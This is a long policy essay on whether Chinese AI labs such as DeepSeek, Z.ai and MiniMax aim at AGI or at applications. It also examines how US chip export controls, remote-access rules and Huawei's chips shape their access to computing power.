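# Whether Chinese AI labs pursue superintelligence or applications, and how access to computing power shapes the choice

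## The terms of the question and the evidence that can answer it

A few Chinese companies, from internet giants such as Alibaba to start-ups such as DeepSeek, train large general-purpose AI models that trail the best American ones by some months. Observers disagree about what these companies are trying to build. Some say the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Others say only American firms are in that race, while China is focused on putting AI to use in factories, phones and hospitals.

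The rival account has many defenders. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes the United States as "obsessed" with AGI and says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and integrating AI into physical products. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists others who hold some version of this view, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Council on Foreign Relations president Michael Froman.

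Both halves of the claim are less certain than they sound. Brookings names two exceptions on the Chinese side, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. These exceptions weaken the claim because the two men's companies make models that developers around the world build on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China pursues applications and AGI at the same time. Several of China's leading scientists expect an early form of AGI to come from embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, mostly through robots. If they are right, developing warehouse robots for sale is also a way of pursuing AGI.

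The surveys that CSIS collects conflict on whether China leads in applications. In one from July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. In Microsoft's figures from November 2025, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. A country can be behind on adoption and still be aiming for it.

### What depends on the answer

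US export controls ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China or require a license for it, and the case for them rests partly on the race to AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay in the High Capacity newsletter, describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, which holds that China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first, so America should deny it the chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, finds the same belief behind current policy and thinks it needs closer examination. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. But in his essay he also finds that the heads of Chinese labs, which train the models and would use the chips, talk about AGI openly and often.

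Wrong guesses about aims also do damage in safety talks. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues warned in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that the two countries' different ideas of AGI may add to misperceptions on both sides. Graylin expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress with Chinese regulators, who worry mainly about information security and content. He is more hopeful about talks on the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists.

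Forecasts also depend on what a lab wants. If it wants to reach the frontier and lacks only chips, better access to chips should bring it closer quickly. If it mainly wants users, much of the new supply will go to inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer held that Chinese firms had built no clusters of 100,000 chips because US controls kept the chips from them. The Skeptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but nobody had gathered them in one place, and took this as a sign of a lack of belief in AGI. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case the stronger, especially on government policy. Companies' motives are harder to judge, because a company that lacks conviction about AGI looks much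 like one that lacks good chips from the outside.

### AGI, ASI and applications

Some of the disagreement is only about words. AGI, in the plain sense, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people across most fields. A company has an application-focused strategy if it puts its money, staff and chips mainly into products and deployment rather than into raising the limit of what models can do. Offering products isn't enough to meet this definition, since even the most research-minded lab offers some.

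Definitions of AGI differ. CSET describes AGI as exceeding human cognitive skills in all domains, which is closer to ASI. Wu, whom ChinaTalk quoted in early 2025, put AGI at more than 80% of human capabilities. In a speech that autumn, which Chan quotes, he described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and ASI as one that surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. A company could therefore sincerely pursue AGI as Wu describes it without planning to build the more capable system that CSET describes.

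At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI by its use, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and to regard it as one long-term goal among several. He based this on conversations at the event, not a survey, and Wu's talk of superintelligence departs from it. This definition is still ambitious. Wu's commercial argument for AGI was that wages make up half of world GDP, so a machine able to do human work would create the world's largest industry. But the definition does not include a point at which whoever gets there first has won permanently.

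The Chinese language adds a difficulty of its own. The standard translation of AGI is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), but tongyong is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose". Two sentences that Chan quotes show the problem:

- 人工智能可分为专用人工智能和通用人工智能. "AI can be divided into specialized AI and general AI." (*People's Daily*, 2023)
- 我们目的地是AGI. "Our destination is AGI." (Liang Wenfeng, 2024)

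A hasty translator could use "AGI" for both the newspaper's term and Liang's. The newspaper contrasts its term with software that does a single task, and by that standard an ordinary chatbot arguably qualifies already. Liang used the English letters for something that nobody had yet built. The newspaper's usage is not entirely consistent, because the same article equates the term with "strong AI" that generalises as people do. Chan takes the newspaper's term to mean general-purpose AI, which is probably right. This ambiguity occurs repeatedly in Chinese government documents and less often in company statements.

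Some people use the term "AGI" even more loosely. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site with more than 2 million visitors. Most of the site teaches people to make money with AI tools, and of the 129 foreign sources it recommends, she counted three that explicitly focus on AGI. She advises deciding what "AGI" means and who "China" refers to before asking whether China takes AGI seriously.

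### Two strategies in one firm

A company can sell applications and pursue AGI, and each activity can help the other. Z.ai, a Beijing start-up that also goes by Zhipu and whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas, has put the connection into a formula. It appears in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

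Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes and that customers pay for. The formula is only a slogan mathematically, since its first factor has no unit. But multiplying the factors implies that a model is worth nothing if nobody uses it or if it can't do anything difficult.

Product sales have so far paid for very little of Z.ai's research. In 2025 the company took in RMB 724 million and spent RMB 3.18 billion on research and development. Its gross profit of RMB 297 million would have covered about 9% of that spending. Investors cover most of the gap, and growing sales help persuade them to do so. Z.ai and its rival MiniMax, both already listed in Hong Kong, are now preparing mainland listings as well. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) connects these plans to the rising cost of computing power, training and expansion abroad.

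Product and research are more closely tied in the case of coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. Z.ai sells one by subscription to more than 242,000 developers. AI research is largely software work, so a lab can use the same tool to build its next model. Several leading Chinese researchers discussed this on a panel in Beijing in January 2026, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, which he counted as an early form of self-learning. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, argued that once the model is the agent and the agent is the product, building a foundation model is essentially building a product.

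Lin also described how the two aims compete for compute. He said that meeting delivery requirements already consumed the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. A chip serving a customer's request cannot run an experiment at the same time. A firm may therefore present both goals as compatible in its annual report even though its managers regularly have to choose which one gets compute.

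### What counts as evidence

Evidence about a lab's aims is stronger when it is harder to fake. Chip spending and abandoned projects are therefore the strongest evidence, prepared speeches are the weakest, and other evidence falls in between.

A prepared speech is good evidence of how a company defines its goal and what it is willing to promise in public, but it cannot show that anyone at the company is working toward that goal. Wu's company rents out computing power, so his forecast of superintelligence also implies demand for that service.

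Statements in stock-market filings are not much better evidence, although the company is legally answerable for them. Z.ai calls itself "driven by the faith in AGI", and MiniMax, in its listing document, commits itself to AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks". Both were addressing potential investors. The companies' plans for spending the money they raised are firmer evidence, but the categories are broad. Z.ai assigned 70% of its proceeds to general-purpose models (China Daily, 2026), a category that includes agents, which are products. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that MiniMax planned to put around 90% of its proceeds into research and development.

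Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, and a founder's answers over several years can show whether the lab's goal has changed. But founders also use interviews to recruit, and they have a reason to emphasize AGI because ambitious researchers would rather hear about it than about sales. In leaked minutes of investor meetings, the speaker did not expect publication but was still trying to persuade the investors. Somebody also chose what to leak, and outsiders can rarely check the wording.

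Expert panels are better evidence than they seem, because the speakers' peers would notice a boast. At the Beijing event, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap with American models might be widening, two days after his company's shares began trading. Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. Remarks against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Complaints about scarce chips deserve a bit less, since they are also requests for more chips, and the moderator closed the panel with such a request.

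Technical reports show what a lab built and roughly how, and outsiders can test many of the claims if the lab also publishes the model. But the reports reveal little about motive. For example, Brookings treats Chinese work on efficiency, such as models that use only part of their parameters for each word, as a separate race. The same methods also let a lab with few chips train a stronger model than it otherwise could, so they fit an AGI goal equally well.

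Hiring costs money, so it is some evidence of what a company wants. Tencent's recruitment of Yao from OpenAI shows that it wanted frontier research skills, but not how it planned to use them. On the panel, Yao stressed Tencent's strength in consumer products and the value that AI could give its users.

Spending is the most useful evidence, but also the easiest to misread. Z.ai's research spending rose by 45% in 2025, while its capital expenditure fell by 84%. The company rents most of its computing power, and this cost does not appear as capital expenditure, so the fall does not by itself indicate a retreat. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, citing MiniMax's prospectus, notes that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own.

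Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed about research computing with the paper's estimates of what it cost to train each released model. Final training runs came to 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The Chinese firms' proportions do not look very different from OpenAI's, but MiniMax spent only $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over a year, against OpenAI's $5 billion.

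These percentages depend on assumed rental prices and a guess at how efficiently the chips ran. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo family the company's share drops to roughly 12%. Companies record the cost of training both video generators and reasoning models as research. Readers therefore can't use a large research budget to distinguish an AGI lab from a product company unless they also know which models the money funded.

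The last kind of evidence is what a company drops or refuses to drop. When 01.AI, the start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, backed away from foundation models, it gave up its own route to AGI, whatever Lee had said before. Abandoning research is hard to fake, but a company may do it because it never much wanted the research or because it ran out of money or chips.

### The questions and the companies

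The same four questions go to every company:

- What goal does it state, and how does it define it?
- To whom does it say so: customers, investors, recruits or officials?
- What does it spend scarce chips on?
- What has it given up, and was that for lack of interest or lack of means?

The strongest case for an AGI strategy would be a company that names the goal to every audience and keeps chips for experiments while paying customers wait. One that mentions AGI only from a stage, and moves its researchers to products when chips run short, is application-focused in practice. Most of the companies fall somewhere between:

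- DeepSeek is a research lab that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, takes its name from founder Yang Zhilin's "moonshot" mission to reach AGI.
- Z.ai spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019, makes the GLM models and has many state customers.
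- ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and a cloud service, Volcano Engine.
- Tencent owns WeChat and has an enormous base of consumers for whatever it builds.
- Baidu, the search company, makes the ERNIE models and operates robotaxis.
- 01.AI is Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, which once trained large models of its own.
- Baichuan is a start-up that Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, later turned towards medicine.
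- MiniMax, from Shanghai, sells mostly consumer apps, including the Hailuo video generator.

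## US chip controls and the computing power Chinese labs have

All of these companies have needed advanced AI chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train small models to learn which designs and data are worth using at full scale. The final training run then uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce one large model. Inference, which is running the model for users, begins when the company releases the model and continues as long as people use it.

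### How experiments, training and inference compete

A rule of thumb, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2020, gives the approximate size of a training run:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to process each token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

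Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and in practice a training run might get a third of that. At that speed, 2,000 H100s would finish the run in about a month.

Inference skips the adjustment step, so it takes two operations per active parameter for each token instead of six. Serving customers therefore uses as much computing as training did once the example model has processed 45 trillion tokens. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day reaches that total in a month and a half.

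The formula omits the extra computation needed for long prompts and for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many trial solutions and learns from the ones that work. It also omits experiments. If the final run is a fifth of all research computing, which is within the range that Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai and MiniMax, developing the example model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations in total.

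A company without plenty of chips can't do all of this at once. It is under more pressure to serve customers than to run experiments, because customers complain or leave when a service slows down, while hardly anyone outside the company notices a missed experiment. Lin Junyang described this situation at Alibaba when he said that deliveries took up most of his side's compute. Building models with fewer active parameters can ease the pressure, since by the formula, halving them halves the compute needed for both training and inference.

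Chips also differ in which tasks they suit. Training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic and how fast it exchanges data with thousands of others. Generating an answer depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads the model's parameters from its memory. Several US rules have restricted some of these properties but not others, so they have affected both how many chips Chinese firms have and what the firms can do with them.

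### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. The rule required a license to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS normally refused these licenses, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. Slower connections make large training runs harder, but good engineers can work around much of the problem.

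A year later BIS closed this gap. The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023, and kept the China-wide licensing of 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). BIS said both sets of controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. The 2023 rule replaced the test of connection speed with one based on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area.

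The table gives rounded figures from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Place in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Made for China with slower connections; restricted in October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Made for China to fit the 2023 rule |
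| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Still above the limit for case-by-case review |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | Chinese design |

The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory faster, so it is poor for training and good for inference. From late 2023, Chinese companies could therefore buy chips for serving customers far more easily than chips for training their next model. This makes a firm's hardware an unreliable sign of its aims, because a firm that wanted to train frontier models would also have bought H20s if they were what it could get.

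The rule of December 2, 2024 tightened controls on the components and machines China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without it, a fast AI processor sits idle much of the time. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US jurisdiction to more equipment made outside the United States. The memory limits applied to stacks sold separately, but memory already built into a permitted processor could still go to China. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, while Huawei had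 more trouble finding memory for a competing chip.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

BIS made a larger concession in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within the rule's upper limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second, but Blackwell chips do not. An H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20, so the US government was now willing to license a good training chip.

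The text on file at the Federal Register sets strict conditions for chip exports to China and Macau. Shipments of a product there may not exceed 50% of shipments to US customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by a company that installs AI hardware, also lists a 25% tariff and third-party testing.

Meanwhile, Beijing was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Within weeks of the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials pressed companies to avoid it. In September 2025 the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. After the H200 became available, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told agents the chip was not permitted. Later that month,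 it reported that the government had approved a first batch.

By discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, the Chinese government secures customers for Huawei but disadvantages labs that would rather train on Nvidia's chips. The government may care more about independence from American suppliers than about having the best model next year. It could also expect the AI race to be long.

China now seems likely to receive few H200s. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Washington's conditions and Beijing's discouragement both made H200 sales difficult, so the halt does not show what effect either would have had alone.

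### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab had the simpler option of renting the chips abroad. US rules regulate exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting out chips to customers who could not legally import them.

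On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to receive Blackwell chips, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

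BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes most of this gap. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer later. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

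Throughout the rule, "Super Intelligence" (SI) means artificial intelligence, not artificial superintelligence, because an executive order requires BIS to use that phrase instead. BIS (2026) also states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual origin for a rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. By the ratings in the table, that is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Running at a third of their rated speed, these chips could train the example model with 40 billion active parameters in about twelve weeks. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take a year and a half, not counting experiments. A lab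 below the threshold can therefore train a respectable model, but a frontier model would take too long.

The limit is also low in dollar terms. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. At that price, renting the roughly 200 B300s needed to reach the limit would cost about $13 million a year, or 6% of what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year.

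The rule restricts frontier training more than applications. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Large consumer platforms can therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend videos and products, while renting the same chips to train a language model may need a license. A company might also still be able to rent smaller numbers of chips at several unconnected sites. That could work for experiments and for serving customers, but hardly for a large training run, which needs its chips closely connected.

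The same document adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt. The rule also leaves chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers, and it formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

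BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still change it. Morrison Foerster says companies should raise the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements are open to dispute.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Regulations are easy to reverse, as happened with the H20, but Congress is close to writing some of these limits into law. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package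 needed. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package.

Faisal's account covers three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access by statute.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
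- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. In negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China to a permission requirement.

Such measures have broad support. Introl reports that the House passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

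### Three sources of supply

Chinese companies obtain computing power by buying foreign chips, by buying Chinese ones and by renting chips abroad.

China's stock of foreign chips includes A800s, H800s and H20s that companies bought while the sales were legal, and an unknown number of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Smuggling does not show up in sales figures, so every estimate of China's chip stock includes a guess about how many chips were smuggled.

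Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's. At the July conference in Shanghai, people who work with Ascend chips told Graylin that the chips were "roughly two generations behind" the leading international ones, and one called them "less than H100" (Graylin and colleagues). Huawei's own specifications support this, giving the Ascend 950DT about half the rated arithmetic speed of an H100 and less than a quarter of a B200's. Labs also lose engineering time adapting their models to the chips, which chip counts don't reflect.

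Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it showed in Shanghai, joins 8,192 Ascend chips. On paper, the system equals about 4,100 H100s or 1,800 B200s, more than five times the computing power a Chinese company may rent at one foreign site without a license. Actual performance will be lower if software or the connections between chips limit it. Graylin considers the approach expensive but viable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each token in inference. The obvious way for a lab to free Nvidia chips for research would be to serve customers on Huawei's, but the lab would earn less from each customer if Huawei's chips are costly to run for inference.

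The other limit is how many AI chips China can make itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. China's chipmakers cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought a usable domestic version was about five years away. They thought it was more realistic to ask for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, but the November rule moves toward tighter restrictions.

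Offshore compute has mattered most for frontier models. Graylin found that Chinese labs still trained these largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through foreign partners. Intermediaries can obscure this arrangement. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, which suggests that operators expect the rule to have an effect.

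### How far behind China is in computing power

No public count covers all AI chips, and the available estimates measure different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public information to add up the performance of large AI computing clusters by location. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies had grown more secretive about their clusters. A cluster in Malaysia is also counted as Malaysia's, even if a Chinese lab rents all of it. The figures are well over a year old, and American companies have built clusters quickly since then.

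China's position looks worse in new chip production. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 2% in 2027. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number he expected it to make, using generous assumptions about Huawei's output. McGuire supports export controls, but even if Huawei made twice as much computing power as he estimated, Nvidia would still make more than ten times as much as Huawei. The estimate excludes other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms buy or rent.

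Denain and Wu's figures for spending on research computing give the best comparison between individual firms. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much in 2024 as Z.ai spent in a year, and about 35 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups that happened to publish accounts, and their spending is a poor guide to that of ByteDance or Alibaba, which have far more money. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since a firm that rents scarce chips through intermediaries may get less for each dollar.

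China's share of world AI compute, counted by where the chips are located, could be near 15% and still be falling, because its share of new production is much smaller. OpenAI plausibly spends around 20 times as much on research as a leading Chinese start-up, but that ratio doesn't apply to the United States and China as a whole.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to difficulties that Chinese labs report. The labs train either on other companies' chips abroad or on domestic chips two generations behind. Graylin mentions congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, which would put China about four years behind. Supporters can see the lost engineering time and expensive domestic chips as evidence that the policy is working as intended.

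Critics argue that the same adaptations show the policy is defeating itself. Chinese labs have learned to train offshore, to connect weak chips into large systems and to get more out of each operation. The Chinese chip industry that grew up behind the controls will remain even if a future president lifts them. Graylin leans towards this view. He thinks the controls still measurably hinder labs and that labs have not fully escaped them at the frontier, but that adaptation has become routine and further tightening will achieve less. Some of the people he spoke to in Shanghai added that scarce compute leaves labs less for safety testing. That is possible, but they had an interest in saying so because they wanted more chips.

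Critics have a good case that the controls gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022, so Huawei would have received support even without the controls. But Chinese internet companies would have had little reason to choose a weaker chip and rewrite their software for it if they could have bought Nvidia's freely.

More efficient methods make Chinese models better without necessarily bringing them closer to American ones. A method that gets more from each chip also works for a lab with twenty times as many chips, and Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can use them too.

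The two sides also disagree about how much a few years matter. If AGI is close and whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage, a delay until 2028 could outweigh almost any long-term disadvantage of the controls. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters more than a lead in 2027. People who think China isn't racing to AGI often oppose the controls for this reason, but a delay can matter even if China isn't trying to win.

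The November rule is testing whether adaptation has made tighter controls less effective. Graylin wrote before it took effect, when offshore compute was still the labs' most important workaround. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag behind competitors could reach nine months. If these forecasts are right, the offshore workaround was temporary, and Graylin underestimated the effect of closing it.

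The rule's effect is hard to isolate because American labs are also making distillation harder. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed those safeguards for a delay at Z.ai that began before the rule could have had much effect. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until mid-February to get their licenses, so most of the damage from the rule is still a prediction.

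## DeepSeek: AGI as the stated goal, with chips as the limit

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was buying AI chips before the United States restricted them and before ChatGPT made them popular. In 2021 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was spending 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, a computer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist 于 (2023) asked him whether the fund had really bought the chips for trading. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few, and that he had mostly been curious about what AI could do.

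### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

That interview took place in May 2023, just as High-Flyer was setting up DeepSeek as a separate company. Asked whether it would train a specialised model for a field such as finance, Liang replied, "We're going to do AGI." He thought language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking may be a process of language. He said DeepSeek would do research rather than build applications. A lab could copy a known model from public papers in a few training runs, he said, but research required many experiments and comparisons, and so more computing power.

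Liang talked to several venture capitalists and found that they wanted products soon and a way to sell their shares, so High-Flyer paid for the plan. He also told Yu that believers in AI, unlike speculators, buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts instead of just renting for a short period. High-Flyer meets that standard, and it made its big purchase when, by Liang's account, most people couldn't see the point of it.

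In a second interview, given in July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said AGI was still the goal and explained how scarce chips affected the research. He said a company that only wanted applications could sensibly copy the design of Meta's Llama models, but DeepSeek had to study new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Together, that meant they needed four times as much computing power, without counting any difference in the number of chips.

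DeepSeek had just released V2, a model built to reduce this handicap. A language model normally stores data on every earlier token in a conversation, which fills up a chip's memory. V2 compressed this data to between 5% and 13% of its usual size. It also used only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek priced the model at 1 yuan per million tokens and set off a price war among Chinese developers.

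Liang said DeepSeek's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and had never been money. He had no plans to raise funds in the short term. He said DeepSeek could make applications if it needed to, but he hoped other companies would build them on its models. He said AGI might take two, five or ten years, and that his staff did not agree on how to reach it.

### The minutes of the investor meeting

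Two years later Liang did raise money, and the fullest account of his aims is a document that purports to be the minutes of a four-hour online meeting with investors. It spread across the Chinese internet in late July 2026. On July 23, Zhang reported for the news outlet Yicai, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. Bloomberg had not verified them either, according to its report in Fortune (2026), and DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions.

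Liang's leaked remarks are probably genuine in substance. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) carried the same message on May 22, two months before the leak. In June, Liu's *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (2026) also mentioned a "four-hour meeting". Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, although invented remarks might have frustrated him too.

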